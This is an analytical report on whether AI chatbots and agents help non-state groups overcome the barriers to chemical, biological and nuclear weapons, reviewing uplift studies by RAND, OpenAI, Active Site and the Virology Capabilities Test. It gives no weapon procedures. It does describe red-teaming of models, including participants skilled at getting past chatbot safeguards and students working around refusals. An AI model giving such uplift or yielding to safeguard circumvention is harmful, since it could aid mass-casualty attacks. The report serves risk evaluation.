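# AI Research Agents, Chatbots and the Barriers to Weapons of Mass Destruction for Non-State Groups

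## Barriers to mass-casualty weapons, and how agents differ from chatbots

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) can kill very large numbers of people in a single attack, and the term covers four kinds. Chemical weapons poison people with toxic substances. Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms or toxins that organisms produce. Nuclear weapons get their force from a nuclear explosion. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The grouping dates to 1948, when a United Nations commission listed these four kinds and added any future weapons with characteristics "comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb", according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990).

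Governments have run nearly all the programmes that built mass-casualty weapons. Non-state actors, meaning people or groups that act without a government's resources or direction, have tried far less often and mostly failed. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, researchers and officials asked whether non-state actors could get useful help from a chatbot, an AI model that answers questions while the person does everything else. Since then, developers have also released AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by using tools, seeing the results and changing the plan. An agent can do some of the work that a chatbot can only describe, so findings about chatbots may not apply to agents.

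Most of the public evidence on AI and WMD concerns biology, because the main obstacle differs from weapon to weapon. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and malicious groups are held back more by lack of access to that material than by lack of knowledge, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026). The Forum, an industry body of AI developers, adds that classified information makes it hard for companies to test their models in this field. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a year-long study based on a survey of weapons experts and interviews with them, also notes that AI cannot produce the material. Biological weapons rely on equipment and published science that are also used in medicine and farming, so knowledge and skill matter more, and researchers outside government can study these openly. Chemical weapons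 fall between the two because they require large quantities of controlled ingredients. Bajema and Zarka warn that the focus on biology may leave nuclear and chemical risks underexplored, so the shortage of published tests in those fields does not show that the risks are low.

### Three barriers

A non-state group that wants a mass-casualty weapon faces three barriers. The knowledge barrier is the difficulty of finding, judging and combining scattered information. Plenty of relevant science is public, but a beginner cannot easily tell a sound paper from a poor one, or know which of two conflicting accounts to trust. The planning barrier is the difficulty of turning knowledge into a workable sequence of steps and changing that sequence when a step fails. The execution barrier is the difficulty of getting materials and equipment, having the necessary hands-on skill, holding a team together and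 keeping the whole effort secret.

A project has to clear all three, so help with information alone may count for little. Many of the experts Bajema and Zarka interviewed said that a group needing AI for basic technical questions probably could not act on the answers. Motive is a separate matter. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the publication that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history, so it is hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge or something else has held people back.

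Much of the argument about AI depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and can hardly put into words. It is central to *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a George Mason University scholar who interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a podcast interview, she describes biologists who can see that their cells are doing well but cannot explain what they see. She also gives an example from physics, in which Soviet researchers reported measurements of sapphire crystals so good that Western colleagues suspected them of making up the numbers. The method involved hanging the crystal from a greased thread. After the Cold War, a visiting Soviet scientist showed a British laboratory that he greased the thread with oil from his own skin instead of animal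 fat. The British team still needed about a year of practice to match his results.

A sentence can convey the trick but not the year of practice. Philip Egert makes a related distinction between two kinds of tacit knowledge in Eden, Egert and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016), a set of reviews of the book. People could state the first kind, although it usually takes direct contact to bring it out. The second can't be put into words and is passed on only through long work side by side. An AI model trained on text could in principle hold a good deal of the first kind, once somebody has written it down. It is much less clear how a model could help with the second.

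Ouagrham-Gormley calls knowledge the main obstacle to biological weapons, and George Mason University (2024) summarises her view the same way. By "knowledge" she mostly means practised skill and the teamwork that sustains it, both of which belong to the execution barrier in the three-part scheme used here.

### A rich group that failed

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, is the standard historical case. It had tens of thousands of members, recruits with degrees in science and engineering, and an estimated worth of about $1.5 billion in 1995. That year, its members released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing twelve people according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* and 14 according to Transformer. The cult's biological programme never caused mass casualties, although Ouagrham-Gormley estimates that the cult spent six years and about $10 million on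 it. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concluded that mass-casualty bioterrorism demands considerably more than money, staff and motivation, all of which Aum had.

Ouagrham-Gormley's explanation is mostly about people. If skill passes between colleagues who work closely together for months, a programme needs experienced staff, a stable team and open talk about what went wrong. Aum staffed its programme with people who had a general education but no practical experience of the work. The leadership set goals that its scientists could not meet and punished failure, so staff reported false results. Egert recounts in his review that the group lost some of its skill when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for fear of discovery. Rosenau adds that sound scientific judgement is difficult in a paranoid and sometimes violent cult. Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara,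 came to suspect that American statements about how easy these weapons are to make were meant to mislead terrorists.

Secrecy, which every illegal programme needs, made all of this worse. To avoid detection, leaders split up the work and limit what each person knows, which cuts off the conversations through which people learn. They also choose staff for loyalty over competence. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, an article that preceded the book, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) found these organisational problems in state programmes as well as in Aum's, and found that they affected covert programmes more. Governments took years even with money and talent. In her Hear This Idea interview, she said that leading virologists at a new Soviet facility needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced colleagues to teach them. American veterans, who had started from nothing, told her that it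 took them about two decades.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, reads the Aum case differently in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. It stresses that the cult completed many of the necessary steps with fewer than two dozen technical members, whereas the American programme of the Second World War employed around 4,500 people. Ouagrham-Gormley holds that Aum failed at every stage. The comparison of staff numbers is weaker than it looks, because the wartime state was building an arsenal and the cult was planning an attack. But Ouagrham-Gormley's verdict is also open to question. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist and another of the reviewers in Eden and colleagues, objects that her book never defines success, so readers cannot judge how reliably the barriers would stop a group with cruder aims than an army's. He nonetheless agrees with her that the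 idea of lone individuals making such weapons at home is a fantasy.

A further objection, from the host of the Hear This Idea interview, was that the groups that tried may have been badly run, and the next one might be run better. Ouagrham-Gormley answered that the bad management results partly from secrecy, because a covert programme has to prefer people it can trust, whoever leads it. This seems right, though it rests on a handful of programmes from the twentieth century.

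As of January 2024, Ouagrham-Gormley was doubtful about AI itself. She argued that new tools create new problems that beginners lack the expertise to solve, and that beginners may not even know whether the tool failed or they made a mistake. Brent and McKelvey (2025) disagree in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and may create a false sense of security, and they cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. In their view, a language model can put into words what such projects need to succeed. The bomb-maker's case shows that difficult technical work doesn't always require an apprenticeship, but it is less directly relevant to biology, where Ouagrham-Gormley's argument rests on the unpredictable behavior of living material.

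### From chatbot to agent

Ouagrham-Gormley gave her view of AI before agents were widely used, so it matters what an agent adds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) defines agents as systems that give an advanced AI model planning, memory, external tools and the ability to carry out complex workflows on its own. An agent works in a loop of planning, acting, observing and revising. The model writes out the steps towards a goal, then issues a command, such as a web search or a short program, which the software around it carries out. That software returns the result to the model as new text, and the model compares it with what the plan required and chooses the next step. The loop runs until the model judges the goal reached, or until a person or a preset limit stops it.

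With a chatbot, a person takes the actions and observes the results. The same model can be used as a chatbot or an agent, and many current products switch between the two, so the terms are best understood as names for ways of using a model. Four features distinguish agents from chatbots.

Browsing lets an agent look things up as it works, follow references and compare sources, while a plain chatbot relies on its training and whatever the user pastes in. In principle, browsing lowers the knowledge barrier, but it only gives access to what people have published, which excludes skills that nobody can write down.

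An agent can run code, so it can do a calculation that a chatbot would only suggest and operate specialised software for its user. That affects the knowledge barrier and, where a plan depends on the results, the planning barrier. Specialised tools can be hard to use without help. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in the public database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, and was soon confused by the technical labels. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told her he expects people to send such queries to agents, which will use the specialised tools and explain the results in ordinary language.

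An agent that persists across sessions keeps notes and files, so it can resume work the following week where it stopped. This mainly affects the planning barrier, because long projects fail when people lose track of what they have tried. It also helps with the record-keeping side of organisation, a small part of the execution barrier, but it does not supply trust between colleagues or hands-on skill.

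An agent self-corrects when it detects a failed step and tries something else. Adapting after failure is half of the planning barrier. Self-correction works best where feedback is quick and clear. A faulty program returns an error message within seconds, but a failed experiment may give no hint of the cause, and unless the laboratory is automated, the agent receives only what a person reports. These features therefore affect the execution barrier least. However, the Frontier Model Forum expects agents to ease some of the practical difficulties of carrying out a complex project, even where the underlying science stays as hard as before.

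A harmless task shows how chatbots differ from agents. Suppose an agricultural researcher wants to know whether ploughing less raises wheat yields in dry regions. She asks a chatbot for search terms, finds forty papers herself, pastes in the abstracts for it to summarise, and copies the yields into a spreadsheet. The chatbot writes a program to analyse them. When she runs it and gets an error, she pastes the error back and receives a corrected version. The resulting chart shows one study's yields about fifteen times higher than the rest. The chatbot has no access to the chart, so it can't help explain the result unless she notices it and asks.

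With an agent, the researcher states the question and the kinds of study she will accept. The agent searches for and downloads the papers, extracts the figures and runs the analysis. When it gets the same error message, it fixes the program without her. When one study looks odd, it goes back to the paper, finds yields in bushels per acre where the others use tonnes per hectare, converts them and reruns the analysis. The next day, it works from its saved notes to add three papers she has found. Her work shrinks from several days to setting the question and checking the answer, but she sees much less of what happens in between. If two of the papers report the same field trial and the agent counts it twice, the result will not look strange and she may well miss the mistake.

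### Why self-correction matters on long tasks

The value of catching errors grows with the length of the task, and simple arithmetic shows how fast. Take a task of 20 steps, each of which succeeds 95% of the time, and assume that a single failed step ruins the whole. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. Now let the agent catch and fix half of its errors. The failure rate per step falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of finishing rises to 0.975²⁰, about 60%. In general, with an error rate *q* per step, a share *c* of errors caught and fixed, and *n* steps,

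chance of success = (1 − *q*(1 − *c*))ⁿ

The same agent would finish a 100-step task 0.6% of the time without correction and about 8% of the time with it. Catching nine errors in ten would raise that to 61%. On long tasks, a modest improvement in checking can therefore look like a sudden new ability.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of failure at another. In practice, a misreading at the start can spoil a dozen later steps. This clustering makes the 36% too pessimistic, as long as each step still succeeds 95% of the time overall, because the failures are concentrated in fewer attempts and more attempts finish without error. But assuming independence also overstates how well self-correction works, because the model that checks the work is usually the model that did it, and a misunderstanding that produced an error can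 also hide it. In the wheat example, the agent caught the wrong units because the number looked absurd, but missed the double counting because no number looked wrong. If the errors that survive are mostly plausible ones like this, "half" is too high an estimate for the errors that matter.

Steps also differ in difficulty, and for weapons this matters more than any correlation. Suppose that 19 steps each succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds 10% of the time. The whole process then succeeds about 9.8% of the time, and perfecting the 19 easier steps would raise that only to 10%. An agent that becomes excellent at everything on a computer does not make the hardest physical step any easier.

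The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review, described agents that lost track of what they were doing in cyberattack tests and could not recover from simple errors without human help, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. The finding does not cover agents tested after the report.

### Uplift, the floor and the ceiling

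Researchers call the help that people get from AI "uplift". It compares how well people do at a task with AI and how well they do with their other resources alone, usually the internet. The simplest measure is a ratio of success rates:

uplift = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI

If 10 people in 100 succeed with the internet alone and 20 in 100 succeed with both the internet and AI, the uplift is 2. A value of 1 means that the AI made no difference. The comparison group matters a great deal because its members can read textbooks too, so a model that recites a textbook is less impressive than it first seems.

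The uplift ratio has to be read alongside the success rates it compares. A rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 is an uplift of 10, but 99 people in 100 still fail. A rise from 50% to 75% adds 25 successes for every hundred people, though the uplift is only 1.5. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio is undefined. It is also unstable when successes are rare, which is a problem in trials such as the one by the nonprofit Active Site, where only 5–7% of beginners in either group finished the core laboratory tasks. Doubling the chance of success on one step of a project doubles the chance of overall success only if the chances for every other step stay the same. If one of those other steps is close to impossible, the overall chance remains close to zero even after doubling.

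Bajema and Zarka use "uplift" only for help that gives beginners skills they could not otherwise attain. But when uplift is defined as a ratio, the term also applies to experts.

AI could add to the danger in two ways. It could raise the floor, which means letting more people do what specialists already do. It could also raise the ceiling, which means enabling something worse than anyone could do before, most likely by people who are already skilled. The Frontier Model Forum makes this distinction for agents that work with biological software, and thinks they could do both.

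Researchers can use the success ratio to measure the floor by giving beginners a known task and counting how many complete it. The ratio is poorly suited to the ceiling, because when a capability is new, nobody in the comparison group has it and the denominator is zero. Measuring the ceiling takes expert participants and some judgement of how much worse the result could be, so the research is harder and less public. Yet the experts whom Bajema and Zarka consulted expected capable states to gain most from AI, and most of the biosecurity specialists who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices.

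## Early tests of chatbots as planners and advisers, 2023–2025

### The warnings of 2023

Much of the early alarm about chatbots and biological weapons goes back to a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In June 2023, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described the exercise in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* A course had asked students who were not scientists to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The students worked in three groups and had one hour, according to Science|Business. From the chatbots' answers, Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training. According to Axios' *Another AI threat* (2023), they recommended that outsiders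 test models before release, that developers remove harmful material from training data, and that DNA manufacturers verifiably screen everything they make.

The conclusion goes far beyond what the exercise showed. No group of students worked without a chatbot, so nobody knows how far they would have got in an hour with a search engine. The exercise also involved no laboratory work. Axios pointed out that identifying a virus on a computer is not the same as engineering it in a laboratory, and Science|Business described the instructions as incomplete. The exercise did establish that the chatbots of 2023 would discuss the subject with beginners and give them relevant answers.

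That spring, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, had carried a box of a dozen test tubes into a White House briefing to show officials how AI might help people learn to make dangerous viruses. The tubes held ingredients that a chatbot had suggested and that could start a pandemic if someone assembled them correctly, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024).

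Casagrande had been testing language models for their developers. He told the US Senate in a written statement that the AI company Anthropic had first approached his firm, Gryphon Scientific, and that the firm had written several dozen questions on critical knowledge to put to the models.

People drew different conclusions from the box. Hiebert (2025), in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, wrote that it had confirmed that anyone with an internet connection could now conceivably create a weapon of mass destruction. Chemjobber (2024), a chemist who blogs under that pseudonym, took the opposite view in *Biological weapons from AI?*. The post quoted Bloomberg's own statement that the materials were not infectious without technical laboratory work, and Chemjobber thought Casagrande had fooled an audience of non-scientists. The evidence fits Chemjobber's view better.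 Casagrande is an expert, he had help from Kevin Esvelt, the MIT professor who also co-wrote the classroom paper, and the demonstration stopped before the stage at which most real programmes have failed. It concerned the knowledge barrier and perhaps the buying of materials, and it could not show whether a beginner would have managed the rest.

Anthropic stated the worry more carefully, in a form that researchers could test. After spending more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts probing its own model, the company reported in *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* that current models could sometimes produce accurate and detailed knowledge at an expert level. In July 2023 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate committee that some steps in making a biological weapon involve knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. He said that AI tools could fill in some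 of these steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably", and that there was a substantial risk that they would fill in all of them within two to three years, according to The Washington Times (2023).

### Two controlled comparisons

RAND, an American research institute, published the first test with a comparison group in January 2024. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) used red teams, groups that play the adversary so that researchers can study a threat. They formed 12 teams of three people and gave each team one of four fictional scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two chatbots from the summer of 2023, which the researchers left unnamed and called LLM A and LLM B. The teams had seven weeks, and no more than 80 hours per member, to write a plan for an attack.

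Eight experts judged the plans, four for their biology and four for their operations, on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored alone at first, then met for two days to argue over their highest and lowest marks, and then scored again. The researchers combined the two kinds of mark into a single figure:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

Viability is the geometric mean of the operations and biology scores, so an uneven plan scores lower than it would with an ordinary average. One team with a chatbot scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, which gives a viability of 2.37 rather than 2.88. The geometric mean suits the subject because a group that can't do the biology gains little from good logistics.

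Plans from the internet-only teams averaged 3.52, and those from the teams with chatbots averaged 3.30. Teams with LLM A did slightly better than the internet-only teams, and teams with LLM B did somewhat worse. None of the plans reached 7, the lowest score rated satisfactory. In interviews afterwards, users of LLM A complained that it refused so many questions that they went back to Google. LLM B answered more freely, but its users had to spend time checking its answers.

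Mouton and colleagues also ran three extra teams. Two were made up of people with operational experience who knew little about biology or chatbots. Even with a chatbot, their plans came last and third from last among the 15. The third team was made up of people skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards, and it wrote the best plan, with a score of 5.24. The chat logs showed that those skills had not mattered, and the team had done well by reading the scientific literature diligently. Its score is also inflated relative to the others, because only four experts marked the plan and they skipped the joint session, which had lowered the other plans' marks by more than half a point on average. The researchers concluded that differences between teams mattered more than access to a chatbot.

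The same month, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which Casagrande co-wrote. The study tested individuals over a few hours instead of teams over several weeks. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had the internet alone, and the other half also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Everyone attempted five research tasks, one for each stage into which Gryphon Scientific had divided the process. The firm based each task on a different biological agent to avoid teaching anybody the whole process.

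Graders scored the answers out of 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which had been written with AI help. With GPT-4, the experts' scores rose by an average of 0.88 points for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness, and the students' by 0.25 and 0.41. OpenAI found no gain in innovation or speed, and people with GPT-4 did not find the tasks easier.

This study can't show whether experts benefit more than beginners, because the two groups used different models. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get past its refusals. The experts' larger gain could come from their knowledge, from their model's direct answers or from both. The students were also older and more experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

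For security reasons, OpenAI switched off GPT-4's browsing and data-analysis tools, which it acknowledged could have made the model noticeably more useful. Participants could therefore use GPT-4 only as a chatbot, and the results do not apply to a model that can search, calculate and check its own work.

### What a non-significant difference shows

Neither study found a statistically significant difference between people with a chatbot and people without one, but the chatbots may still have made a difference. Walsh (2024) objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND had overstated its result when it announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. There were few teams, and they had only written plans.

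The p-value in RAND's significance test was 0.64. This means that if the chatbots had no effect, ordinary variation between teams would still produce a gap at least as large as the observed 0.22 points about 64% of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

A high p-value means that the data fit the assumption of no effect, but they may fit other assumptions equally well. The scores that Mouton and colleagues published for each team imply a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to about 0.8 points better. A gain of 0.8 points would not be trivial on a scale where the average plan scored between 3 and 4, but a gain of two points is hard to reconcile with the data. RAND's exercise is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect from those two chatbots,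 but little evidence for or against a modest one. The low quality of all the plans is a firmer finding, since even an extra 0.8 points would have left nearly every plan well short of satisfactory.

OpenAI had more people but split them into four groups of 25. A standard formula gives the smallest true difference that a trial of this kind has a four-in-five chance of detecting, with *n* people in each group:

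detectable difference ≈ (1.64 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*)

The result is in standard deviations, which measure how far scores typically lie from the average. The 1.64 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the four-in-five chance. For *n* = 25 the result is about 0.7, which statisticians would regard as a fairly large effect. To detect an effect half that size, OpenAI would have needed 100 people in each group.

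OpenAI also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold for statistical significance by the number of comparisons. With five measures, five tasks and two kinds of participant, the study allowed 50 comparisons. Without a correction, two or three of these would pass the 5% threshold by chance even if GPT-4 had no effect. Correcting for all 50 would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without the correction.

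Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that this correction was a mistake. He wrote that it is meant to restrain researchers who try many unrelated comparisons and report the lucky one, whereas OpenAI had an obvious main question, whether access to a model makes people more accurate. He also observed that the experts with GPT-4 were ahead on all five tasks in OpenAI's count of high scores, and compared this to five coin tosses all coming up tails, which has a 1-in-32 chance.

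His first point is good. The coin comparison is weaker, because the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to include slightly better biologists, it would tend to do better on every task. Marcus also noted that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 succeeded and only one of the 25 without it, which he called a fourfold difference. But suppose that five of the 50 experts would have succeeded with or without GPT-4. A random split would put at least four of those five in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. Such small numbers justify little more than a larger trial, which Marcus also wanted.

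Scientists set the usual threshold for statistical significance low to avoid reporting effects that aren't real. OpenAI pointed out that for a warning system, missing a real effect may be far worse, which is another reason to be wary of the threshold here. On that view, its study is weak evidence that GPT-4 gave experts a little help in finding and assembling information. The company described the gain as "at most a mild uplift" and said it did not know how large an increase would be dangerous.

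OpenAI's graders gave no credit for later steps when a participant had missed an early one. This matches real work, where an early failure stops everything. But as Walsh noted, someone who made one early mistake and got the rest right would score about the same as someone who knew almost nothing. If GPT-4 often helped with later steps, the accuracy scores would leave out part of that help.

### Information that was already online

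The main objection to the warnings of 2023 was that chatbots only repeated what anyone could look up. Both studies lent it support. Mouton and colleagues judged that the troubling answers their teams obtained mostly matched information that was easy to find on the internet, and one team said its chatbot saved time but offered nothing beyond the published literature. OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous material its participants found without AI. Because attacks have still been rare, the company suspected that the bottleneck was access to a laboratory or expertise in using one. Chemjobber similarly suggested that anyone with the intent would learn more from a university library.

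Jonas Sandbrink had already published a reply, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023). He accepted that nobody yet knew whether chatbots taught such subjects better than search engines did, but he listed ways in which they could. A chatbot can combine many sources into one account and pitch it at the reader's level. It can also bring up a factor the user did not know to ask about, which a search engine rarely does because people search for things they have already thought of. Sandbrink mentioned a hypothesis that Aum Shinrikyo's lead scientist had failed to grasp a basic distinction between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. A reader with that kind of misunderstanding can search for a long time without discovering it.

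Jasper Götting, a researcher at the pandemic-preparedness nonprofit SecureBio, made the same case to Transformer. He said there is "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting a combined answer by typing a question and having to hunt for the pieces, probably without success.

Sandbrink and Götting describe a real difference in convenience, but it should have had some effect on the results. The comparison groups in both studies had the whole internet, so if tailored explanation had been a great advantage, the people with chatbots should have written clearly better answers or finished sooner. In OpenAI's study they took as long as everyone else. The models could explain this, since they were early and, in RAND's case, hampered by refusals. Later results gave somewhat more support to Sandbrink's view. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Strategic Warning for AI Risk* described a small study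 in which the company's newest model gave novices some uplift on a planning task, although the best plan still contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Larger trials with beginners followed.

Planning exercises cannot easily show how much chatbots help, because so much of a plan can be copied from published sources. Sandbrink's argument applies best to troubleshooting, where a person has a particular problem that no document describes.

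### Advice on failed experiments

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues released in April 2025, deals with this kind of problem. Seth Donoughe, one of its authors, told TIME that AI models were known to be good at academic information, but that nobody was sure whether they could give detailed practical help. In a typical question, as Donoughe describes it in Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, the test-taker learns what a researcher has been growing, under which conditions and for how long, and what has gone wrong, and must then identify the most likely cause.

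Fifty-seven virologists helped to develop the test's 322 multiple-choice questions, many of which include images. Contributors drew on niche problems from their own experiments, according to *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which built the test with SecureBio and others. The Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #52* explains that the developers designed the questions to be hard to answer with a web search and that virologists with doctorates validated them.

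For a human baseline, the researchers gave each expert questions from the expert's own sub-field, leaving out any that he or she had written or reviewed. This was fairer than giving everyone the full test, because a specialist in one family of viruses may know little about the methods used for another. The experts could use the internet, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, released that month, scored 43.8% on the whole test. It also outscored 94% of the experts when compared with each one on that expert's own questions.

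Models had improved quickly in the same comparison. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, had beaten 53% of the experts and its o1 model 89%. The lead over humans was also unusually wide here. By contrast, on ProtocolQA, a test about common laboratory protocols, o3 scored 78%, just below the human experts' 79%.

These results weaken the claim that chatbots only repeat what a search would find, at least for troubleshooting in virology. Experts with a search engine got fewer than a quarter of the questions right, and o3 got almost twice as many. The results also bear on the debate about tacit knowledge. Götting told Transformer that his team was initially shocked, and that he came to think people call such knowledge "tacit" partly because they cannot hold so many separate facts in mind without years of experience to connect them. A model can hold that many facts, but this does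 not provide the manual skill that comes from practice.

However, o3 got more than half of the questions wrong. An experienced virologist might recognise a bad suggestion and ignore it, but a beginner would mostly have to find out by trying it, and each attempt takes time and materials.

Multiple-choice questions also leave out most of the work. By the time a question is written, someone has already run the experiment, noticed that it failed and decided which details matter, and the test supplies a list of possible answers. A beginner in a laboratory has to do all of this without such a list, then carry out the remedy by hand and deal with whatever goes wrong next. The test therefore measures how good a model's advice is for someone who can describe the problem well and act on the reply. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies a much newer model and still uses the test,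 also distinguishes risk-relevant knowledge from the ability to carry out misuse from beginning to end.

Hendrycks and Hiscott went further in AI Frontiers. They reasoned that the top virology programmes produce only a few hundred people, whereas hundreds of millions can use a chatbot. They concluded that the risk of a deliberate release had grown by orders of magnitude. In doing so, they counted everyone who can get expert advice as having expert skill. But they did distinguish advice from action, and wanted developers to restrict expert-level virology agents to vetted users. Several AI companies responded to the test by adding safeguards, and developers' thresholds for stronger protection soon became a separate dispute.

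Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4, RAND's two unnamed chatbots and o3, so the scores from 2023 to 2025 set no upper limit on what current chatbots can do. When models scored below experts on question tests, developers could cite the results as a reason not to worry. By early 2026, models outscored experts on most biology tests, according to an essay from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Developers can no longer point to low scores for reassurance, but high scores do not show that a beginner could do the work. The essay recommends regular trials, perhaps twice a year, in which people attempt the tasks themselves.

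## Trials of AI help for beginners, on computers and in the laboratory

Two studies from February 2026 compared beginners working with and without AI. AI more than tripled beginners' accuracy in the study done on computers, but in the laboratory study about as many people finished without AI as with it.

### Eight weeks at the bench

The nonprofit Active Site ran the laboratory study in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. It was a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets AI help, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report that 153 people took part. Most were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. Seventy-six could use the internet but no AI, while the other 77 could also use the leading models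 from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous questions and answers, so refusals should have mattered much less than in RAND's exercise.

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no teacher and no written method. They knew the goal of each task and had to work out the rest, including which items to request from a stock list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could retry tasks as often as they liked. All five tasks were standard laboratory skills that virologists also use, and the materials were low-risk. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks, including cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing outside the body.

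Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial began, so they could not pick a more favourable one afterwards. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial, but before they knew who had been in which group. In exit surveys, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

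The trial covered only part of the execution barrier. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, nobody had to keep the work secret, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. Some other conditions were harder than they might be elsewhere. Participants had to stop after eight weeks, could not ask anyone for help, and had agreed not to study the subject at home.

### Nine people finished

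Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The interval is this wide because only nine people finished. For a ratio of two success rates, a standard approximation for the uncertainty is

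standard error of ln(ratio) ≈ √(1/*a* + 1/*b* − 1/*n*₁ − 1/*n*₂)

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of people who finished and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups. With four and five finishers, the first two terms add up to 0.45, and the last two take away less than 0.03, so the number of finishers matters far more than the number of participants. The standard error comes to about 0.65. Multiplying and dividing the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.65), which is about 3.6, gives a range of 0.22 to 2.8, close to the published one. With ten times as many people finishing at the same rates, the factor would shrink from 3.6 to 1.5.

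Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary of the trial, also points out that one or two lucky participants can change the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate, 7.8% to 6.6%.

Hong and colleagues had expected the tasks to be much easier, with success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. A trial of 150 people would have had a 90% chance of detecting a gap of that size. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The main result is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence about a moderate one.

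The few who finished seem to have been unusually capable. In the internet group, 18% managed the second core task and 12% the third. If success at the two tasks were independent, one or two people would have managed both, but five completed all three tasks. The pattern was weaker in the AI group, with about two expected and four observed. Hong and colleagues also tested participants' nonverbal reasoning. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly twice the odds of success at cell culture (an odds ratio of 1.9), about the same improvement as having AI (1.8). In RAND's exercise, too, differences between teams had a larger effect than the chatbot.

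### Progress short of completion

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and individual ability. They estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Given the model and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. They estimate an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

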